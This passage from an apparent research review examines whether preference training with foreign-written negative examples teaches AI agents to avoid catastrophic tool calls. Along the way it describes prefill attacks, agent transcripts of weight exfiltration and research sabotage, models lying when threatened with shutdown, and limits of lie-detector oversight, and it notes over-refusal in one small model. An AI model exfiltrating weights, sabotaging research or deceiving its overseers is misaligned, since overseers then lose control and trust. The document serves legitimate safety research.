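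Models' answers about authorship depend on more than whether they recognize the text. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should lean towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea. Earlier results were also mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one group found models picked the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the passage that another model had changed in a story they had written. Overall, the models did better than chance, but the results varied a lot depending on which model wrote the story and which one changed it.

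G. and Lindsey showed directly that a model's report about foreign text can differ from its reaction to that text. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct an open request, such as to think of a food, and began its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model later reported correctly that someone had inserted the opening. When the researchers replaced its stored representation of the request with that of a request to describe haggis, the model stopped reporting an insertion, even if they made the change after the answer was complete. The part of the change in the surprise and entropy representations had no effect on the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The model therefore seems to reach its verdict by comparing the text with a stored intention, while its uncertainty responds to surprise by another path, so a model that fails to report foreign text may still be reacting to it.

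### Inserted text in conversations

A *prefill* is text that someone else puts in a model's turn so that it appears to be the model's work. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues studied how models respond to prefills in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), mainly because many safety tests depend on them. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings of the question, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

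They inserted text in three ways:

- the beginning of a train of reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence
- the first 25 words or so of the answer
- a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual preference. The researchers recorded *detection* if the model, when asked, labeled some of its earlier text as not its own, and *resistance* if its final answer departed from the position in the inserted text.

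Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending on the method, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered conversations) was therefore 55–68%, where chance is 50%. Across all models and conditions, detection accuracy and resistance were only weakly correlated (0.08). With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 49% of cases, often without flagging anything. With an inserted opening, it flagged the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases.

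To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. The table shows odds ratios for the four models that detected insertions above chance. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and one of 4.7 would raise a detection rate from 20% to 54%.

| | Detection: another model's wording | Detection: against preference | Resistance: another model's wording | Resistance: against preference |
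|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, style mainly affected whether they flagged the text, while disagreement with their preferences mainly affected whether they went back to their own answer. The figure of 1.6 for Opus fell to about 1.1 after adjusting for differences between questions. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since another model's wording made no difference to its detection rate.

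The insertions that weren't reworded came from the tested model itself, which had been told to argue for a given position, and this instruction was evidently enough to change its voice. When the researchers also showed it five of its own ordinary responses to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for openings and from 9% to 0% for earlier answers. Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for openings. Resistance also fell, but by less. Having a model imitate its ordinary responses is therefore a plausible remedy for foreign negatives, though here it changed only what the models reported, and nobody trained a model on the results.

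At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the insertions in capital letters with many exclamation marks. Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of these, but DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder flagged none. Those two models probably do process such text differently from their own, but the question doesn't get them to report the difference.

The wording of the question affects the accuracy of stronger models too. Opus 4.5 reached 96% balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning that opposed its preferences when it could reason before answering, but accuracy fell below the standard result in every condition when the question no longer mentioned the possibility of a prefill attack.

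### Transcripts of agents

In the study's closest case to catastrophic actions, Opus 4.5 judged 500 transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed agents doing seriously harmful things, such as copying a model's weights out of a company or sabotaging research. Opus said that 88% weren't its own work. It's hard to get a model to produce such behaviour naturally. The resulting shortage of on-policy negatives creates the training problem, and it also left Wang and colleagues without comparable transcripts by Opus itself. They therefore couldn't tell whether Opus had noticed the foreign style or would disown any transcript of serious misconduct.

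The tests on harmless work included both a model's own transcripts and transcripts from other models. Under one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on software-repair tasks and 52% on chats, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. When the question didn't mention insertion, Opus's accuracy on the software tasks fell to 54%. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to claim a software run as their own if it had succeeded, so their answers partly reflected the quality of the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the whole thought process behind a successful repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had carried out.

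One source cue came from the researchers' own software, which added hidden tags of encoded data to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but the tested models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. On chat logs, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without. On software tasks, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without, but that is a difference of only four of the 47 transcripts. A developer who takes negative examples from another model's logs could include similar tags without seeing them.

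To compare models on equal terms, Wang and colleagues also took 198 conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Fourteen models rated how likely it was that the turn had come from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, while GPT-4o scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Because the tested models hadn't written the original turns either, this measures whether a model notices a break in style within a conversation, not whether it recognizes its own writing. Which model supplied the replacement made little difference. When the models only had to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases.

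### From recognising a source to training on it

None of these studies trained a model on positive examples in its own voice and negative examples written by others, then measured how the model itself arrives at a dangerous action. The link between a model recognizing its own text and this training failure is therefore an inference, though it has some support.

The gradient can use any internal feature that affects the token probabilities, whether or not the model would report it. Because DPO measures changes from the reference, the low starting probability of foreign text doesn't affect the margin by itself. But the model's activations also reflect how surprising the text is, and the model could learn to respond to that. Suppose the policy learns to become less certain after surprising text in its own turn, so that tokens it used to give a probability of 90% now get 60%. Each such token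 loses about 0.41 in log-probability, so about 125 of them lower the negative's log-probability by 50. With $\beta=0.1$, that alone gives a margin of 5. The log-probability of the agent's own route would hardly change, because that route contains little surprising text.

Models can learn to recognise authorship when they are trained to do so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites work in which fine-tuning made models very good at recognising their own text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) includes a condition in which a model is trained to claim another model's text. In those experiments, only the source of the text predicts the right answer, whereas authored negatives also differ from the positives in how dangerous they are.

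Evidence suggests that source cues also affect other judgments. Models that grade answers sometimes favour their own, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes this bias as real but small, varied and largely a matter of style. One study it reviews found that graders prefer text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity can't fully explain the bias, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found a clear bias on a coding benchmark among the outputs with the lowest perplexity. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing words with synonyms weakened the bias, but having the grader paraphrase its competitor's answer strengthened it. The paper attributes this to agreement with the content, which becomes the main influence once the differences in style are gone.

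A model doesn't necessarily use everything that a researcher can read from its activations. G. and Lindsey could easily decode the model's entropy from its activations, but changing that representation had almost no effect on the model's output. In the prefill study, another model's wording often made Claude models flag a text but barely changed what they did next.

Content changed the models' behaviour much more. When Wang and colleagues switched from harmless preferences to questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. It usually treated the objectionable text as its own mistake or blamed the question. So, at least in a conversation, a capable model already responds strongly to bad content without needing to notice that someone else wrote it, and training on negatives could build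 on that response instead of on style. Tests on a finished model can't show which of the two the training will strengthen, because an update can teach the model to use a cue it previously ignored.

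## What happens when good and bad examples come from different sources?

Several groups have trained chat models on pairs in which the chosen response came from one source and the rejected response from another. In the main experiment on safety, models trained on such pairs were far easier to talk into giving harmful answers than models trained on pairs they had written themselves. Foreign text did much less harm when both responses in a pair were foreign, and in one study of honesty, a model learned more from foreign mistakes than from its own, so the evidence doesn't show that models should learn only from their own text. None of these experiments trained an agent to avoid a catastrophic tool call.

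### Seven ways to build safety pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven ways of building pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a data set for safety training. They used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, and then with DPO on one of the seven sets of pairs. To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

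In three of the sets, the chosen response always came from another source and the rejected one from the model being trained. In two sets, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by several models. The baseline was the original SafeRLHF pairs, which other models had written and people had labelled. For the remaining set, the model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model again picked the best and worst. The table shows the share of successful attacks.

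| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer | Own | 64% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Own | 56% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger open model | Own | 50% | 68% | 55% |
| Best of six small models | Worst of the six | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Best of eleven models | Worst of the eleven | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer | SafeRLHF's other answer | 27% | 41% | 26% |
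| Own | Own | 16% | 29% | 14% |

With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The gap between 56% and 16% is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the order of the two pools. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general prompts and tested knowledge and reasoning, each model's average scores differed by at most two points, so a developer who checked only such benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect the mixed pairs.

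The results are less clear on a second measure of safety, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the usual refusal phrases. On this measure, text from the pool of eleven models did at least as well as the models' own text in all six cases. But the measure is crude. After training on its own text, Mistral-7B-v0.3 used none of these phrases in 68% of its answers, yet its answers had an average harm rating of only 1.3 out of 5.

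When each pair combined a GPT-4o answer with one of the model's own, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. From then on, the pairs had very little effect on the weights. When the model had written both answers, the loss stayed fairly high and came down slowly.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. When one response in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from the model itself, the classifier scored nearly all the chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. When both came from the model itself, the scores overlapped. Across all the models and data sets, attacks succeeded least often where the classifier did moderately well. Where it did very badly, the two responses may have differed too little in safety, or the labels may have been inconsistent. The link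 between classifier performance and attack success is a correlation across data sets that also differ in other ways, and the classifier could use the content of the responses as well as their style.

### Which cue was it?

If the models learned to recognise a source, it should be possible to find out which features they used. Wang and colleagues tested three candidates on the set that pairs SafeRLHF's preferred answers with the model's own. The attack rate on that set started at 51%, which matches their result for Llama-2-7B.

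- Choosing pairs so that both sides had the same average length gave 49%.
- Removing formatting habits such as speaker labels, list symbols and leftover markers gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 found both responses equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

None of these figures clearly differs from 51%, given the size of the test. So either the cue was subtler than length, simple formatting or relevance, or the shortcut explanation is incomplete. The controls don't show which is true, because each removed only one habit, and the remaining habits may identify the source nearly as well.

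Differences in label quality could also explain the results, without any stylistic shortcut. In the three worst sets, the source alone decided the label. The models had already been through safety fine-tuning, so some of the rejected answers were probably decent refusals, and training on those pairs would make the models' own refusals less likely. In the set where both answers came from the model itself, a reward model had compared them first, so the rejected one was usually worse. The experiment therefore changed the quality of the labels along with the source. The full table of results also omits the models as they were before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the mixed pairs made them less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

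Two rows of the table allow a more controlled comparison because they share the same chosen responses. On average, 57% of attacks succeeded when the rejected response was the model's own text, and 26% when it was SafeRLHF's other answer. The rate fell by 27 to 37 points in each of the six models. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training works better the closer the data is to the model's own output. This comparison goes against that, since far fewer attacks succeeded after training on pairs with none of the model's own text than on pairs with some. It fits the view that the problem comes from a systematic difference between the chosen and rejected responses. But the two rows again differ in human labeling too, because people had judged SafeRLHF's other answer to be the worse one.

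### The same responses with different labels

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) kept the responses fixed and changed only the labels. For each of 60,000 general prompts, Gemma-2-9B wrote one answer and Mistral-7B the other. In the first data set, a reward model chose the better answer, and about 70% of the chosen answers came from Gemma. In the second, Gemma's answer was always the chosen one. The answers had the same styles in both data sets, but style predicted the label only some of the time in the first and every time in the second.

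The models did better with the reward model's labels. LLaMA-3.2-1B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 14.2% to 20.0% with those labels, and fell to 10.3% with the fixed ones. The difference was small for LLaMA-2-7B, which rose from 12.6% to 14.1% with the reward model's labels and to 13.3% with the fixed ones. With fixed labels, both models ended below their starting point on three of the four chat scores.

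Some of the damage must come from wrong labels, since Gemma's answer wasn't always better. To see what the models had learned, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the two responses in each pair, using samples of 200 pairs. They then counted the share of differences that were relevant to quality and went in the right direction. In the training data, the share was 39.9% with the reward model's labels and 36.3% with the fixed ones. When they compared LLaMA-3.2-1B's answers before and after training, it was 34.2% with the reward model's labels and 23.3% with the fixed ones. The gap therefore grew from under four points in the data to about eleven in what the model learned. The chosen answers also tended to contain more emojis, and such habits turned up in the trained models' output. These results concern general chat, but they are better evidence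 for a source shortcut than the safety experiment, because the responses didn't change.

### The mirror image of foreign negatives

The foreign text was on the chosen side in the safety experiment, but with authored negatives it is on the rejected side. The source predicts the label equally well either way, so the loss can collapse just as fast.

Suppose every pair in the constructed two-feature example now contrasts safe foreign text with dangerous text in the model's own voice. When the margin reaches 5, the weight on the action is 0.5, as before, but the weight on style is −1.5 instead of 1.5. The model's own dangerous text has become 1.65 times less likely relative to its own safe text, the same as with foreign negatives, so the model has learned equally little about danger within its own voice.

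Foreign text in the chosen responses makes everything in the agent's own style less likely, including the refusals it would otherwise have written. Foreign text in the rejected responses makes the agent's own style more likely, so its ordinary caution should survive. The high attack rates may therefore be partly due to damage that foreign negatives wouldn't cause. Pan and colleagues found that chosen responses matter more to DPO than rejected ones, which is another reason not to expect the same percentages with foreign negatives. Foreign negatives would probably leave an agent about as dangerous as it was, rather than make it much more dangerous.

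*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The developers used the model's own answer to an unsafe request as the rejected response and tried two sources for the chosen one. Refusals written by people had high perplexity for the model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other things it had learned. Neither happened when the model wrote the refusals itself, prompted by a system message. The report gives no numbers for this comparison. Wang and colleagues' models had the opposite fault, refusing too little, so a mismatch between sources doesn't always cause the same fault.

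At least one experiment, though not about safety, used the model's own text as the chosen examples and foreign text as the rejected ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of a smaller related model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and fell to 63.2 when the preference was reversed. Since the model already wrote the chosen answers by default, the gain must have come from the contrast with the weaker ones. This suggests that foreign negatives can teach something useful, but the effect was small. The two Llama models also probably differ less in style than an agent and a safety engineer do.

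### The dispute over delta learning

Geng and colleagues generalize from this and other experiments in their delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can improve from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it could write itself. If so, developers could do without strong models and expensive judges by labeling every answer from one small model as chosen and every answer from an even smaller model as rejected.

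This arrangement worked, although it ought to invite a shortcut. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks before DPO. Training it to prefer Qwen-2.5-3B's answers over Qwen-2.5-1.5B's raised this to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the model's original preference data, in which GPT-4o had ranked answers from much stronger models. The recipe also matched the standard data for another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. It preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of cases, and training on its labels gave 62.9, so labeling by source alone did no harm here.

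But one of their own experiments shows how strongly DPO can amplify a difference in style. They built pairs in which the chosen response had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 of these sections before training and 81.1 afterwards, with nearly every word as a new heading. When the two-section response was the chosen one, the model wrote 1.1, and when both responses had three sections, it wrote 6.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-section responses reduced the average to 4.4, because it taught the model to imitate them. DPO taught the model to favor more sections over fewer, and it went on to write far more than any training response contained.

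Curci and colleagues tested the recipe on other models and found the opposite. They started with an existing data set of answers written by many models and ranked by a judge model. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. On four benchmarks of instruction-following, truthfulness and mathematics, training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points. Training on the replacement data lowered it by 0.14 points on average across five such pairs.

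During training, the single-pair models scored the chosen response above the rejected one more often than models trained on the judged data, by about 27 percentage points, but with no matching gain on the benchmarks. Length accounts for some of this. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, and Gemma2-27B's were longer than Gemma2-9B's in 87%. But in the pairs of OLMo2 models, the larger model's answer was longer less than half the time, and the data was no more useful for training OLMo2-1B-SFT.

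Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other patterns in the answers to one set of school mathematics problems. They reduced each answer to eleven formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and a boxed final result, excluding length. A simple classifier using only these features could tell chosen answers from rejected ones with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. In the second case, a policy could have fitted every pair of answers on those problems without using the mathematics at all.

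They didn't remove the habits and train again, so this doesn't prove that the habits caused the poor results. Instead, they had nine models write the answers and chose which answer to prefer using each model's general benchmark level rather than a judge. The table gives the average change on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model in training | One pair of generators (average of five pairs) | Nine generators | Many generators and a judge |
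|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more generators closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap for the three smaller models, but none of it for Mistral-7B. Most of the benefit came from instruction-following, where Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points after gaining nothing from single pairs. Better labels, better answers or both must explain the rest of the gap. The experiment doesn't show how the sources would affect a harmful action, because all seven benchmarks measure abilities.

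The two groups used different generators, trained different models and used slightly different forms of DPO, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. Single-pair data was also sensitive to the learning rate. At the highest rate, Curci and colleagues often saw large losses, and they had to extend their search to much lower rates than the original data needed. Even a consistent difference in quality can fail to improve a model. Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion one, and both pairings left the trained model worse than before.

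On capability benchmarks, a difference in style may also be part of the skill. If the larger of two sibling models tends to write out more intermediate steps, a model that picks up this habit could do better at mathematics, whether or not it learned which answers were right. An engineer's clipped sentences have no such connection to whether a model deletes databases. So even if Geng and colleagues are right about capabilities, their results are only weak reassurance about authored negatives.

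### When both sides share a source

Taking both responses from one model removes the source as a cue, but it doesn't guarantee that training will teach what the labels stand for. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model answered 3,500 mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on four kinds of pairs, covering every combination of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers. The larger model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with each kind of pair, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Correctness therefore accounted for about a point at most, and the rest of the improvement must have come from something the labels weren't meant to convey.

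Preference pairs made from a model's own text have also failed in safety training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the development of a Brazilian-Portuguese chat model with about a billion parameters. Its developers tried DPO three times to stop it from complying with harmful requests, and all three attempts failed. Two used pairs from other sources. The third used the model's own refusals as chosen responses and its own observed harmful answers as rejected ones, which is about as on-policy as such pairs can be. A model this small may be a poor guide to larger ones, but the case shows that taking both responses from the model itself isn't sufficient.

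Fresh samples from the model being trained are not always better for general training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares them with a fixed set of responses. The fresh samples were three times as effective as the fixed set for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. According to the paper, a model at an early stage of alignment needs variety, which its own samples lack, while a model at a later stage needs high quality. If so, rewriting every example in the model's own voice could remove variety that is useful to some models. The comparison covers general preferences, and the results may differ for a severe, rare action.

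### Confessing a foreign mistake

In a 2026 experiment on honesty by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, training on mistakes from another source worked clearly better than training on the model's own mistakes. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, trains a model on short conversations. In half of them, the model answers a factual question incorrectly, the user asks whether it lied, and it admits that it did. In the other half, it answers correctly and says it told the truth.

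Chaurasia and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4.1, varying the origin of the wrong answers while keeping the questions, format and wording of the conversation the same. They sampled ten answers to each question of a multiple-choice test and kept the questions that the model got right between 40% and 80% of the time. The on-policy version used wrong answers from these samples, while the off-policy version used a wrong option that the model had never picked.

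The difference appeared when the researchers tested the models outside the training task. In one test, a system prompt told the model to defend a given answer and conceal any mistake in it. The model's score was the rate at which it confessed to a mistake when the answer was wrong, minus the rate at which it did so when the answer was right. The model trained on foreign mistakes scored 48 points, while the one trained on its own mistakes scored 5, the same as GPT-4.1 without the training. In another test, the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, such as obtaining the user's email address, and then had to answer questions about that goal. When the questions were direct, the model trained on foreign mistakes came close to the top score, and the one trained on its own mistakes scored far lower.

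On factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, the model trained on foreign mistakes was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes and 9% for the untrained model. The error rate rose because the method teaches the model to write the wrong answer as well as the confession.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty. One is that a model may believe its own mistakes, so training it to "confess" them teaches it to deny what it thinks is true. They compared mistakes that the model made in an average of 13% of its samples with mistakes it made in 65%. Training on either kind led to about the same result on the tutor test, well below the result for foreign mistakes, so the strength of the belief doesn't seem to explain the difference.

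The other possible explanation was that on-policy training had taught the model a narrow habit of disowning its own answers. If so, it should have rejected its own wrong answers and accepted foreign ones, but both models rejected 89% of foreign wrong answers. The model trained on its own mistakes did disown more of its own answers (47% against 27%), but that can't explain why its honesty failed to carry over, which remains unexplained. The result also comes from one closed model and largely from one random seed. And the experiment can't separate the effect of an answer being foreign from the effect of it being improbable, because foreign answers are by construction ones that the model gives almost no probability.

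The self-report fine-tuning result doesn't transfer directly to catastrophic actions, for three reasons. First, a model that confesses only has to judge a mistake already in its context, whoever wrote it. To avoid a catastrophic action, an agent has to become less likely to write the steps that lead there, and it would hardly ever have written the foreign steps anyway. Second, self-report fine-tuning makes the bad text more likely, while safety training on negatives makes it less likely. Third, the mistakes were foreign only in content. The wording was the same in both versions, so the model couldn't tell them apart by voice. The experiment does show that a model can learn something that generalizes well beyond examples it would never produce, so foreign origin alone doesn't make an example useless.

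### Lie detectors and a change of voice

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a distinction learned from one source holds for another. The researchers trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones. They used it to decide which answers an expensive, reliable labeller should check before the model went through preference training. The standard data came from people and frontier models. For comparison, the model in training wrote its own truthful and deceptive answers, with prompts that induced it to lie and a judge model to verify the results. The researchers then tried all four combinations of the model's own text and foreign text for the detector and the preference data.

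Detectors did worst when they were trained on foreign text and applied to the model's own. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such a detector wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers when its threshold was set to catch nearly all lies. At 70 billion parameters, a detector trained on the model's own text also did badly on foreign text. When the 70-billion-parameter model's detector was trained on the same kind of text it was applied to, it raised few false alarms at thresholds that caught up to 90% of the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to train the detector on the same kind of text that they use to fine-tune the model.

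Each data set in this set-up had truthful and deceptive answers from the same source, so the detector couldn't use the source to predict the label. A detector trained on one voice still didn't work well on the other. If the engineer writes both the good and the bad runs, which worked in the two-feature example, the agent might likewise learn to tell safe from dangerous actions in the engineer's style but do so poorly in its own.

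The mismatch harmed the final models less than it harmed the detector. At 70 billion parameters, rates of undetected deception after training were nearly the same in all four combinations. At 8 billion, models trained on foreign preference data were *more* honest than those trained on their own. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the foreign answers were shorter and cleaner, which may have made the difference between truth and lie easier to learn. Elsewhere in the study, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned a shortcut, beginning nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these answers were truthful, but the opening seems to have earned a high reward regardless of what followed.

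Training data written by models themselves didn't solve the problem of generalisation either. Earlier lie detectors had done poorly on new kinds of lies, and one suspected reason was that they had learned from lies the model would never tell. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by getting open models to lie in twelve settings, for example by threatening them with shutdown if they played chess too well. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect such lies. On the kinds of lies in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning, and training on a more varied mixture of lies didn't help.

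Whether a detector worked on a new kind of lie seemed to depend on surface similarity to the lies it was trained on. A detector trained on cases where the model denied that it could read pictures made of text characters also worked when the model pretended to be bad at chess, since both involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help detect lies told in a role. The labels were noisy (a second check changed about a quarter of them), and Hopkins and colleagues didn't run a matched comparison with lies from other sources, so we can't tell from the study how much it helped to use lies in the model's own voice. The results do suggest that when the source no longer reveals the label, a model may learn another narrow feature instead.

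## What has been tested on agents that call tools?

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on examples of a catastrophic action written in a style unlike its own, then measured how often it still takes that action in its own runs. The closest studies each cover part of the question. Preference training can teach a model the format of a tool call along with the decision, and a model's safe behavior can come to depend on the names of tools. But in one study, training on other models' runs made agents clearly safer in their own, so training on foreign examples doesn't always fail.

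### Decision and format

An agent can write the same tool call in several ways. In a customer-service task, it might look up a customer with a tool named `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, or with the same tool under the name `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. It might put the call after the word "Action:" or wrap it in tags. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, split the log-probability of a call accordingly. If $u$ is the decision (which tool, with which arguments), $\phi$ the format and $s$ the situation so far, then

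$$\log\pi_\theta(u\text{ in format }\phi\mid s)=G(u\mid s)+H(\phi\mid s,u)+\text{constant}.$$

When DPO compares an expert's decision $u^+$ with a wrong one $u^-$, the policy's part of the margin becomes

$$\underbrace{G(u^+\mid s)-G(u^-\mid s)}_{\text{decision}}+\underbrace{H(\phi\mid s,u^+)-H(\phi\mid s,u^-)}_{\text{rendering}}.$$

Training can widen the margin through the action part or the rendering part, but only the action part concerns what the agent does. Here both actions have the same format. An authored negative with an odd `TOOL:` prefix would give training much more room to widen the margin through the rendering part.

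Chen and Yuille get their negatives from the model in training, which they call the student. At each step of an expert's run, the student proposes four possible next actions. Software discards any it can't parse and any equivalent to the expert's decision, then keeps the most probable of the rest as the negative, which it never executes. Before each update, it picks one of four formats at random and writes the situation, the expert's action and the student's mistake in that format. The argument assumes that the effect of rendering averages out over the formats, leaving the effect of the decision. A second kind of rewriting inserts a failed call and its error message into the history without changing the right next action.

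Chen and Yuille removed the rewriting to see what it contributed, then tested two small models on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, and on a perturbed version of it. The perturbations, such as renamed tools, reordered arguments or irrelevant extra tools, don't change which call is right. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen3.5-2B: standard | Perturbed | Gap | Gemma3-4B: standard | Perturbed | Gap |
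|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 57.1 | 52.3 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 |
| Imitation with rewriting | 83.4 | 81.1 | 2.3 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 2.3 |
| Preference training without rewriting | 88.0 | 76.6 | 11.4 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 10.4 |
| Preference training with rewriting | 90.9 | 85.5 | 5.4 | 76.5 | 72.8 | 3.7 |

Without the rewriting, the models did nearly as well on the standard benchmark but lost more than ten points when its surface changed, a drop that a developer testing only the standard format would hardly have noticed. Qwen still scored far higher on the perturbed benchmark than it did with plain imitation, so it had learned a good deal about which call to make. The rewriting also applies to the imitation loss that runs alongside DPO, so the preference loss may not have caused the gap. Because both actions in a pair always had the same format, the experiment doesn't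 show what happens when only the rejected action looks odd.

In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated shop customer over many turns. A 9-billion-parameter model solved 21.7% of these tasks after imitation and 41.4% after the full method. Imitation with rewriting reached only 23.8%, so most of the gain came from the contrast with the student's own mistakes. A method that applies DPO to whole successful and failed runs averaged 20.9% and varied widely between random seeds, which suggests that comparing actions at a single step helps.

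All of these mistakes are ordinary task errors, such as a wrong tool or argument. An agent that deletes a database once in a million opportunities would almost never propose the deletion among four samples. It might propose it after mistaking the directory for an old copy, but an expert's run doesn't include that mistake. Chen and Yuille say the method's main limitation is that it can't reach situations that only the student's own behaviour would create.

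### Negatives at the exact step

Kovalenko and Redchych test something closer to irreversible harm. Their simulated office, EffectWorld, has 18 tools, each labeled as only computing, reading data, making a correctable change or doing something destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive, because the recipients can't unread it. A program replays each run and flags every destructive call that the user hadn't confirmed, so the count doesn't depend on a judge model.

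Each negative example shares its conversation with a good example up to the step where the mistake occurs. At most 400 of the 7,580 pairs show a destructive action in place of a request for confirmation. The rest cover other mistakes, such as redundant look-ups or wrong arguments. In those 400, a rule created the rejected turn by editing a correct one, so authorship doesn't reveal which turn is correct. The model had also already trained on thousands of correct runs in this scripted style, which must have made its own output more like the script.

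All the variants started from that supervised model and trained for another 300 steps. The control trained only on more positives, while the others also trained on the pairs. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested every model on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools were absent from the training data. Destructive calls in the shop pay for an order, cancel one or request a refund.

| | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
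|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4% | 7 |
| Supervised training | 82.6% | 24 |
| Control | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood training | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 |

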